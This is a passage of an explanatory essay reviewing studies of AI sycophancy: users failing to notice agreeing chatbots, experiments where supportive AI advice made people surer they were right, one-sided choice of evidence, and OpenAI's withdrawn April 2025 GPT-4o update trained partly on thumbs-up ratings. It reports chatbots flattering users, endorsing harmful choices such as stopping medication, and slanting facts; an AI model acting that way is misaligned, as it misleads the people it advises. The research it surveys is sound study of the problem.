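Trust also makes people less likely to check. Li and colleagues found that less trusting learners correctly reported more errors. Their follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), lists overtrust and mental overload among the reasons people miss errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its initial answer was wrong but more accurate when it was correct.

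Many of Bo's students did see a difference between their sessions but attributed it to their own prompts. One blamed poor results with the agreeing chatbot on asking uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended. Even a student who noticed that it had simply validated ideas added that the prompts might be why.

They were partly right, because the chatbots were about equally accurate on open-ended questions, and a broader question would probably have got better advice from the agreeing one. The researchers had encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses because, in pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people just asked what was wrong with the code. But students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often, so their prompts don't explain why only one usually corrected them.

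Students who blamed themselves had noticed a difference but misjudged its cause. Users who make the same mistake are unlikely to complain, because they think their question was at fault.

### An upbeat tone as a warning

Three students associated an upbeat, agreeable tone in everyday chatbots with poor answers and treated it as a sign that a chatbot might be making things up. One said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude." This supports part of the claim being tested, that an ingratiating manner puts at least some users on their guard. Two others said a friendly tone encouraged them.

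But the three students who used this warning sign still didn't name any difference related to sycophancy, based on the participant numbers in the paper. One noticed a difference in formatting and the other two noticed nothing. The student who would have preferred a rude chatbot was also the one who blamed uninformed questions for the poor results.

Tone did little to help users tell the chatbots apart because both could sound friendly. In the paper's illustration, the agreeing chatbot calls the user's insight well-founded, while the correcting one says "Great idea" before pointing out the misconceptions. A user who became wary of pleasant replies would have reason to distrust both.

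The agreeing chatbot had instructions to begin every response by fully affirming the user's query, yet most students didn't notice its agreement. This suggests that such open approval is a weaker warning than the claim implies. The experiment had no flat-toned chatbot, so it can't show whether a flat tone would have made the agreement harder to spot.

Shi and colleagues give further reason to doubt that praise reliably alerts people. Only 17 of their 34 participants recognised a reply full of excessive flattery as manipulative, even with a neutral reply beside it. Some of the others may have noticed the compliments but thought them harmless, because people expected chatbots to be nice. In another scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming at first but felt deceived after seeing a more responsible reply.

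### What 24 students can establish

Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with so few students, the true rate among similar novices could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. So most such novices would probably miss the difference under these conditions.

The count also depends on how the interviewer asks. Many students said at first that they had noticed no difference, then listed some when pressed to reflect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed chatbot replies with planted faults. In one group, participants named the fault in 38% of the faulty replies and said they had noticed it in 50%. The figure rose to 73% when it included replies where they only suspected something was wrong. An interview that asks people to describe a difference will probably miss some who only suspected one.

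Students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and most asked between two and ten questions, so they had little time to learn how it tended to respond. But the experiment may have made noticing easier than it usually is, because ordinary chatbots don't receive a list of the user's misunderstandings. The researchers acknowledge that supplying this list may have made the contrast between their chatbots artificially large.

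Bo and colleagues report that neither everyday chatbot use nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who noticed sycophancy. Their sample is far too small to show that these factors don't matter, since they estimated five effects when only seven students had noticed. Among less frequent chatbot users, a one-point drop in knowledge on the two-point scale could have made the odds of noticing anywhere from more than a hundred times lower to more than thirty times higher. The students were also all novices, so the study could not compare them with experts.

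Other evidence on experience is mixed. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors, while Shi and colleagues found no clear link between how well people said they understood AI and whether they recognized manipulation. Having seen sycophancy before made little difference among the students in Bo's study. Four of the 12 who recalled it from everyday chatbots noticed a difference related to sycophancy in the experiment, as did three of the other 12.

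Frequent chatbot users seem to have been less affected by the agreeing chatbot, even though they weren't clearly more likely to notice its agreement. Perhaps people learn from experience to give every chatbot's advice a little less weight, which would partly protect them from agreement they don't notice.

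## Agreement mistaken for objectivity

Bo's students could run their programs to see whether the advice had worked. People seldom have a test like that for an assistant's answer about a quarrel with a friend or an argument over gun control, so they have to go by how fair the answer seems. Two large sets of experiments suggest that an assistant can seem fair while taking the user's side.

### Verdicts on a quarrel

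In March 2026, Science published three preregistered experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants saw either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a critical reply that presented the readers' case in GPT-4o's usual style.

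One of these experiments also varied the style of the reply. The other told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. In the remaining experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as the opposite for the rest.

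Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the supportive AI and the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
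| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' messages to the other person differed in a similar way. After critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after supportive advice.

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, probably because they arrived with opinions that eight rounds of chat could only partly shift. Someone imagining a stranger's dispute has little to go on except the story and the reply. These live chats are closer to ordinary use, but forum users had not judged the conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. That support was still sycophantic, because the chatbot would have given it whatever they had done.

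People also rated the quality of replies about 9% to 15% higher when the AI supported them. In the style experiment and the live chats, they trusted the supportive AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

### Warm and machine-like replies

An ingratiating tone didn't seem to put people on guard against supportive advice. In the style experiment, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to keep the content but sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of the AI's support on either. In O'Brien's (2026) *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, concluded that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions".

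This is evidence against the idea that people discount agreement less when its tone is flat. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the effect on people's belief that they were right could have differed by almost half a point between the styles without reaching significance. But the whole effect was about two points, so most of it doesn't depend on warmth.

However, formal prose can lack warmth and still contain plenty of praise. In a separate test of the models, GPT-4o told someone who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that the intention to clean up was "commendable". If the machine-like replies in the experiment contained similar remarks, the experiment compared two kinds of flattering agreement and did not test quiet agreement.

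Style did affect one of the trust ratings. Moral trust, the belief that an adviser has integrity, rose by an estimated 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the AI supported the user. A warm style reduced that gain by 0.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval that barely excludes zero. The 0.61 appears to be the estimate for machine-like replies, in which case support barely raised moral trust when the replies were warm. Users in Sun and Wang's study likewise found an agent that adapted to their views less authentic when it also complimented them. A friendly tone may therefore slightly lower people's opinion of an agreeable adviser without making them less sure that they were right.

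Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.64 points higher on quality than those who thought it came from an AI. But the supposed source didn't significantly affect how strongly they believed they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People who trusted the AI less were persuaded about as much, so a low trust rating doesn't show that someone has discounted the advice.

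### Who called the chatbot objective

In the experiment that varied the source, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Supportive advice did more to convince people that they were right, and to make them less willing to make amends, when they saw the adviser as more objective. This fits the idea that agreement does most harm when people mistake it for impartial judgement. But participants rated the adviser after reading the advice, so some may have called it objective because it had already persuaded them.

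Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, an article about the research, reports that participants called the supportive and critical AIs objective "at the same rate", which suggests that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint come from participants' written comments about the AI. About 7% of those who got support described it as objective, fair or unbiased, as did 8% of those who got criticism. More than 90% of each group didn't mention objectivity, and many of them may have noticed whose side the AI was on. The preprint describes the count as exploratory for this reason.

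The comments show that some people mistook one-sided support for impartial advice. One explanation in the Stanford article is that the AIs rarely said outright that users were right and instead used language that sounded neutral and academic. One user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply excuses the deception, but its clinical tone makes it sound impartial.

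Users also had little chance of noticing what the supportive chatbot left out. In the live chats, it addressed how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies. A user who complains about a friend may not notice that the friend's point of view is missing, particularly if the reply is long and thoughtful about the user's own.

### Political arguments

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Participants saw the chatbots that validated their views as unbiased and the ones that challenged their views as highly biased.

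*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their perspective, one instructed to question it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment, with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The samples were roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so neither party's supporters alone account for the pattern. The research was still a preprint in January 2026.

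Participants who called the challenging chatbot biased had a point, because it was instructed to argue with whatever they believed. But they failed to see bias in the validating chatbot, which was just as one-sided. A general suspicion of AI would have lowered both chatbots' fairness ratings, but participants seem to have been suspicious mainly of the one that disagreed with them.

The conversations also changed people's opinions a little. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

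In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots either validated or challenged people's views, and some also gave facts about the issue. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme and certain because of the one-sided choice of facts. Someone who learned to distrust the pleasure of being agreed with could therefore still be swayed by the facts an AI chose to present.

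### One's own view as the neutral point

Social psychologists have an explanation for why agreement seems fair. In the 1990s, Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term naive realism for people's tendency to assume that they see the world as it is. People who assume this tend to expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, and to see those who disagree as ignorant, irrational or biased.

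Suppose opinions on driverless cars run from 0 (far too dangerous) to 100 (entirely safe), and a sceptic stands at 20. She thinks the facts support 20, so a balanced reply at 50 seems tilted towards the car industry, while one at 25 seems about right. An enthusiast at 80 would find the same balanced reply tilted the other way. An assistant would seem fairest to both of them if it told each roughly what they already thought.

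In a classic experiment published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought the same reports were biased in its favour. This became known as the hostile media effect. Because both groups had watched the same footage, the disagreement had to come from the viewers. Rathje and colleagues' chatbots gave people different replies, so their result fits the same explanation but doesn't separate the effect of people's own views from the effect of the replies as cleanly.

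Naive realism also explains how people can sincerely want an honest assistant and still favour one that agrees with them. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked what they expected from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Someone who is confident of her opinion will see agreement as a sign of truthfulness. In moderation that is sensible, since a source that gets things right will tend to agree with people who have good reasons for their views. But an assistant's agreement isn't evidence that the user is right if it adjusted its answer to suit her instead of reaching it independently.

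Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, which is one reason their experiments had no neutral condition. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that people judge fairness by distance from their own opinion. If they did, a neutral reply should seem slightly hostile. People describing a quarrel may expect criticism and take its absence as support, whereas a partisan watching the news is more likely to feel entitled to hear that her side is right.

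People don't always see a challenge as biased, either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants try three chatbots, those who most wanted to continue with the challenging one were more likely than the others to say that it gave the most objective advice. They were a minority, and they may have chosen it because they enjoy an argument. But some users evidently regard disagreement as a sign of independence. They may do so more readily when they have asked for advice about a personal problem than when the chatbot is attacking their politics.

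### Knowing that chatbots flatter

Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the Science paper, told Stanford University that users know models behave "in sycophantic and flattering ways" but don't realise that this sycophancy makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the paper, put more emphasis on what people miss. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she said that the subtle sycophantic comments feel good and that "we're not really aware of these dangers".

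Jurafsky could be right about what people know in general, even if the experiments show that they fail to recognise sycophancy when it happens to them. A user can believe that most chatbot advice is too kind and still think she deserved the agreement she got, much as one of Sun and Wang's users thought the agent agreed with him because he had made good points. Naive realism makes it tempting for her to treat her own case as an exception, because the facts seem to her to be on her side.

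*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers some evidence on whether general awareness of sycophancy helps. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments, donations and public policy, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's effect on people's choices did not differ significantly between those who named sycophancy or flattery as a salient downside of AI and those who didn't. In Bo's experiment, too, students who remembered sycophancy from everyday chatbots were hardly more likely than the others to notice it.

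General attitudes to AI may still have some influence. In Cheng and colleagues' style experiment, supportive advice did more to convince people they were right if they had a positive attitude to AI. But a positive attitude doesn't imply ignorance of sycophancy. Plenty of enthusiasts have read about flattering chatbots, and some sceptics dislike AI mainly for other reasons.

People can also misjudge whether a chatbot agrees with them at all. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that researchers had introduced as a Democrat or a Republican and set up to agree or disagree with them. When asked afterwards whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views, 73.4% gave the answer the researchers intended. Across the four combinations of party and stance, the figure ranged from 96.5% to 53.6%, which is little better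 than guessing. Some of the errors may have occurred because the chatbot didn't stick to its assigned stance. The party label may also have led people to expect agreement from their own side and disagreement from the other.

### Compared with an ordinary assistant

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, how right people felt differed by one point between a supportive chatbot and a critical one. The supportive chatbot may have made people surer, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both, so the difference doesn't show how an ordinary assistant affects people. The researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat users' actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, yet The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) calls it "more impartial".

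Experiments that compared affirming chatbots with impartial ones have found weaker effects on people's judgement. In a study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had a single conversation with an affirming chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who talked to an impartial one, and were no less able to take that person's perspective. In their three-week experiment, users of the affirming chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the impartial one.

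Rathje and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without special instructions. According to Iyer, it did not make attitudes to gun control significantly more extreme. The researchers had expected it to.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. Participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, then chose, either with or without talking to a chatbot first. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions tended to choose differently. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between them by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it flattered people and favoured the side they were leaning towards. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

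Ordinary assistants may do more harm in personal quarrels, where they side with the user very readily. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on Reddit disputes in which readers had blamed the poster, and on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the conversations from the live-chat experiment, both supported users about as often as the chatbot that had been instructed to be supportive. That chatbot is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary one on this subject, although the earlier turns may have influenced how the models continued the conversations. But the experiment had no group that thought the conflict over alone, so it can't show whether an ordinary assistant leaves people surer that they were right than they would have been without one.

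## Agreement through the choice of evidence

An assistant can take the user's side without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. The flat reply to the driverless-car sceptic did this. If she checked each statement, she would find it true, but she would not learn about the benefits the reply left out.

### What five true points are worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that driverless cars are too dangerous, and an assistant gives her five points that suggest they are. How much these points should change her estimate depends on how the assistant chose them.

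A neutral adviser mentions any relevant facts that come up. Suppose each point has a 60% chance of supporting a user's view if the view is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A supporting point is then 1.5 times as likely if the view is true, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, each one she hears multiplies her odds by 1.5. Five supporting points raise even odds to about 7.6 to 1, or a belief of about 88%.

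But if the assistant would have offered five supporting points whether or not the view was true, those points aren't evidence either way, and her belief should stay at 50%.

She may not know which kind of adviser she has. If she thinks it is equally likely to be neutral or to support her every time, hearing five supporting points out of five should make her about 96% sure that it is slanted, and her belief should rise only to about 52%. An occasional opposing point makes the slant harder to spot. Suppose the slanted adviser would offer one a fifth of the time, and she hears four supporting points and one opposing one. She should then be only 71% sure that the adviser is slanted, and her belief should rise to 58%. A user who suspected nothing would reach 77% from the same points.

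The example treats all points as equally strong. In practice, an adviser that says only true things may find few strong points for a user's wrong view, so a strong argument deserves some weight even from a slanted source.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a chatbot under this constraint. In each round, the simulated user voiced an opinion, and the chatbot reported whichever of two facts better supported the opinion. For example, if one fact was that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other was that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, a user with doubts about the flu shot would hear about the child. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% certain of something false.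 Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who reasoned perfectly, went wrong less often but were still vulnerable. They quickly caught a very sycophantic chatbot if it could invent facts. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled them more than one that could lie. The researchers suggest this is probably because selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them. The simulations show that even an ideal reasoner can miss a slanted selection of facts, but they don't measure how often real people miss one.

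### Ignoring what is missing

People often neglect missing evidence even when they know how the evidence was selected. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

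In one round, participants saw 150, usually guessed high, and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate was 110. Participants' estimates averaged 119. In a comparison group that saw 70 in place of each hidden number, estimates averaged 110.

Many participants averaged only the numbers on the screen. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but a reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half. Enke concludes that many people had not thought of the hidden numbers.

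Arguments have a similar effect. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students one side's arguments in a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors would favour the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told the students that the jurors had read both sides, but the students' predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. These students were also more confident than people who had read both sides, though generally less accurate.

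In a later experiment, predictions were 7.1 votes higher after students read the plaintiff's arguments than after they read the defendant's. Asking them first how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be reduced this gap to 2.7 votes.

A user could therefore notice that an assistant is showing her only one side and still give its points too much weight. But nothing in these experiments suggested that the computer or the lawyers' arguments were meant to please anyone. A user who suspects that an assistant is trying to please her might discount its points more.

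### Examples that always fit

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested the effects of selective evidence with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples that fitted it, such as 8-10-12. These always passed because the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

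In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the triples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Each of the 557 participants used one of five versions of the chatbot. The results for four of these versions follow.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
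|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An example that fits the user's guess is misleading because it would be strong evidence if it came from an impartial source. The ten even numbers up to 20 form 1,000 ordered triples, allowing repeats, and only 8 of these go up by two each time. If 8-10-12 turned up as a random example of the hidden rule, it would therefore be 125 times as likely under "even numbers going up by two" as under "even numbers". But if the chatbot chose it because the user had guessed "going up by two", it is no evidence for that guess.

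Batista and Griffiths also prove that examples chosen in this way make each rational user more confident but, on average, bring users no closer to the truth. Suppose 100 users each think one rule has a 30% chance of being correct and another has a 70% chance, and each guesses a rule with those probabilities. After a long conversation, about 30 users will be almost certain of the first rule and about 70 will be almost certain of the second, whichever rule is correct.

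The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its instructions covered running the game but not picking triples, and the results suggest it usually picked ones that fitted the guess. It may have treated each guess as a request for a supporting example. Training on people's ratings may also have taught it to agree, and a fitting triple continues the conversation more naturally than one that contradicts the user. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) treats confirmation bias as a problem in language models' own attempts at this kind of puzzle, so the chatbot might have chosen fitting triples without any tendency to please.

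Praise doesn't explain the poor results either. The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none on which numbers to show. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the unmodified version, though the difference is small and could easily be chance.

The comparison between the unmodified chatbot and random examples is striking, but it was exploratory. In a planned comparison, people who saw triples that broke their guesses did not find the rule significantly more often than people who saw fitting ones (p = .143). The researchers describe the unmodified and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in how often people found the rule, and fewer than 11.9% of people found it with either chatbot. People also dropped out at different rates,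 with final confidence ratings missing for 16.1% of those who saw random triples and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones.

The changes in confidence are more convincing. People who saw triples that fit their guesses grew surer of those guesses, which were mostly wrong, so they evidently didn't discount the examples enough. The experiment has no reported measure of whether they noticed that the triples depended on their guesses.

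### Advice on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann found that slanted advice can also do some good. Their 30 tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill and deciding how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. Conversations with the chatbot lasted about three minutes and began with a statement of which way the participant was leaning.

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side in its choice of arguments. The researchers measured this slant as 29 percentage points, which is the sum of two gaps, one for arguments for choosing more and one for arguments for choosing less. Their estimates imply that the chatbot raised a given argument about 40% of the time when the argument supported the user's leaning and about 26% of the time when the argument opposed it. On average, 62% of the arguments in a conversation supported the user. When the researchers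 sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments.

Some of this slant may be reasonable. Someone who leans towards savings may dislike risk, which is relevant to what she should do. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a rational adviser should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and tries to isolate sycophancy by comparing how models respond to the same opinion from the user and from a third party. Conlon and Schwardmann did not make this comparison.

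Even so, this chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chatbot. The reduction fell to 0.13 when the researchers used how certain people were of their choices in three either-or tasks instead of the choices themselves. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the chatbot.

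One extra sentence in the more sycophantic version's instructions told it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Supporting arguments rose to 77% of the total, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

This version pushed people's confidence further apart, though not their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how certain they were that the right answer lay on a particular side of a threshold, such as above or below $1.50 when sharing money. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in these ratings between people with opposite leanings by 0.12 standard deviations. People became surer of their own side, as one would expect if they didn't fully discount the slanted advice.

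### How both results can hold

In the number puzzle, the chatbot's main contribution was a triple that fitted the user's guess. The decision chatbot also supplied opposing arguments, explanations and calculations. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards taking on more counting jobs and mentioned doing 20. The chatbot calculated that 20 would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5, and warned that the work might drag, and the participant settled on 10.

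Opposing arguments can also have a disproportionate effect. Someone who leans towards an option has probably already thought of reasons for it, so a reason against it is more likely to be new to her. She could therefore learn more about the other side than about her own from a conversation in which 38% of the arguments oppose her leaning.

The puzzle also gave people little chance to find their mistake. In Wason's original, a player could try 2-4-7 or 10-6-2, but here the chatbot chose the triples. *Failing to Falsify* points out that a triple that fits a guess can still prove it wrong if the true rule is narrower than the guess. But most guesses in this puzzle were probably narrower than the true rule, since 2-4-6 suggests regular steps, and a triple that fits a narrower guess can't show that it is wrong. In the decision tasks, people could ask follow-up questions and get answers that went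 against their leaning.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Batista and Griffiths compared the unmodified chatbot with an unbiased source of examples, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with no conversation at all. Neither study made both comparisons, and an assistant can easily be more useful than no advice but less useful than impartial advice. But making Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot more sycophantic reduced its benefit, which suggests that making it less sycophantic might have increased the benefit.

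More similar choices aren't always better, however. In a task about how much to pay into a shared fund, the ordinary chatbot told a reluctant participant that contributing 40–50% would be a middle ground. If it often suggested compromises like this, people's choices would converge whether or not they had learned anything. The smaller errors show that people learned something useful in tasks with correct answers, but it is harder to say whether a more moderate choice was better when the task depended on personal preference.

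### A slight dislike of excess

After each conversation, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyability on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which version of the chatbot they had used. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyability. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference was not significant at the 5% level.

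Users therefore seem only slightly sensitive to excess. The choice of model mattered more, since the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness than GPT-4o. Participants also had a better chance than most users to notice a difference, because each talked to both versions and knew that the chatbots might vary in style. A slightly lower rating doesn't mean that people discounted the advice, because the version they liked less was also the one that made them surer of their own side.

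The ratings can't show what people disliked, because the added instruction made the chatbot choose more one-sided arguments and also become more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks. The compliments may have irritated some users, while others may have wanted to hear the case against the side they leaned toward. A user could even have found the conversation less useful because it told her less, without noticing that it was slanted.

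The share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted people's final choices better than the chatbot's agreeableness did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, rather than validation, made political attitudes more extreme. But users' own messages helped shape the chatbot's replies, so people who were already determined may have drawn more support from it. People may also be swayed by one behavior and annoyed by another. To find out whether they reacted to the compliments or the slanted arguments, researchers would need one chatbot that adds compliments without changing its arguments and another that slants its arguments without adding compliments.

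## What user ratings reward

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated each chatbot soon after using it, and their ratings barely fell when its advice became more one-sided. Developers train models on similar ratings from their users, so a fault that users don't mark down can spread to the next version. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update after a similar problem.

### The GPT-4o update

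OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, such as better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

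Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally fine. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side and their patterns of use.

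Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process tracked it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

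If OpenAI's account is right, professional model testers noticed a change in manner but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testers were told to focus on tone and style, which makes their oversight more understandable.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

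Users had complained about both praise and agreement. The DeepLearning.AI article says they found the model obsequious. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, a news report from the following week, says they noticed it constantly agreeing with them, even in potentially harmful situations. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's second explanation added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

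Agreement of that sort is unusually easy to recognise. Most people know what a sensible friend would say to someone about to do something rash, so they don't need a second conversation for comparison. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of whether users would have objected to an assistant that calmly took their side on driverless cars. OpenAI doesn't say how many people complained about praise and how many about agreement.

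The episode counts against the idea that people reliably mark down flattery, because the A/B test favoured an openly flattering update. One possible reason is that users give a thumbs-up based on what they have seen so far, and a compliment that is pleasant the first time may be grating by the twentieth. In its first explanation, OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Averages can also hide a strong minority reaction. If six users in ten slightly prefer a new version and the other four can't stand it, a count of preferences will favour the new version.

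### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. For training, it planned to change how it collects feedback and to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

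*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a benchmark in which one language model plays the user in 20-turn conversations with a chatbot, starting from 30 prompts on subjects such as conspiracies and mania. On this benchmark, ChatGPT was much less sycophantic and pushed back more with GPT-5 than with the earlier GPT-4o, which matched what people were writing on social media. However, GPT-5 also graded the replies, and conversations about mania and conspiracies test the kind of agreement that had already caused an outcry. A model could improve a great deal on them and still give sceptics and enthusiasts different answers about driverless cars.

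### How a thumbs-up becomes a habit

During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI uses signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. People can't rate every response a model writes in training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

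The weight given to each signal can decide which behaviour wins. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced reply about driverless cars at 0.8 and a reply that quietly agrees with the user at 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the balanced reply at 0.5 and the agreeing one at 0.8. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total, the balanced reply wins by 0.77 to 0.62. With equal weights, the agreeing reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The agreeing reply wins whenever the ratings signal counts for more than 40%, even though nobody has decided to reward agreement.

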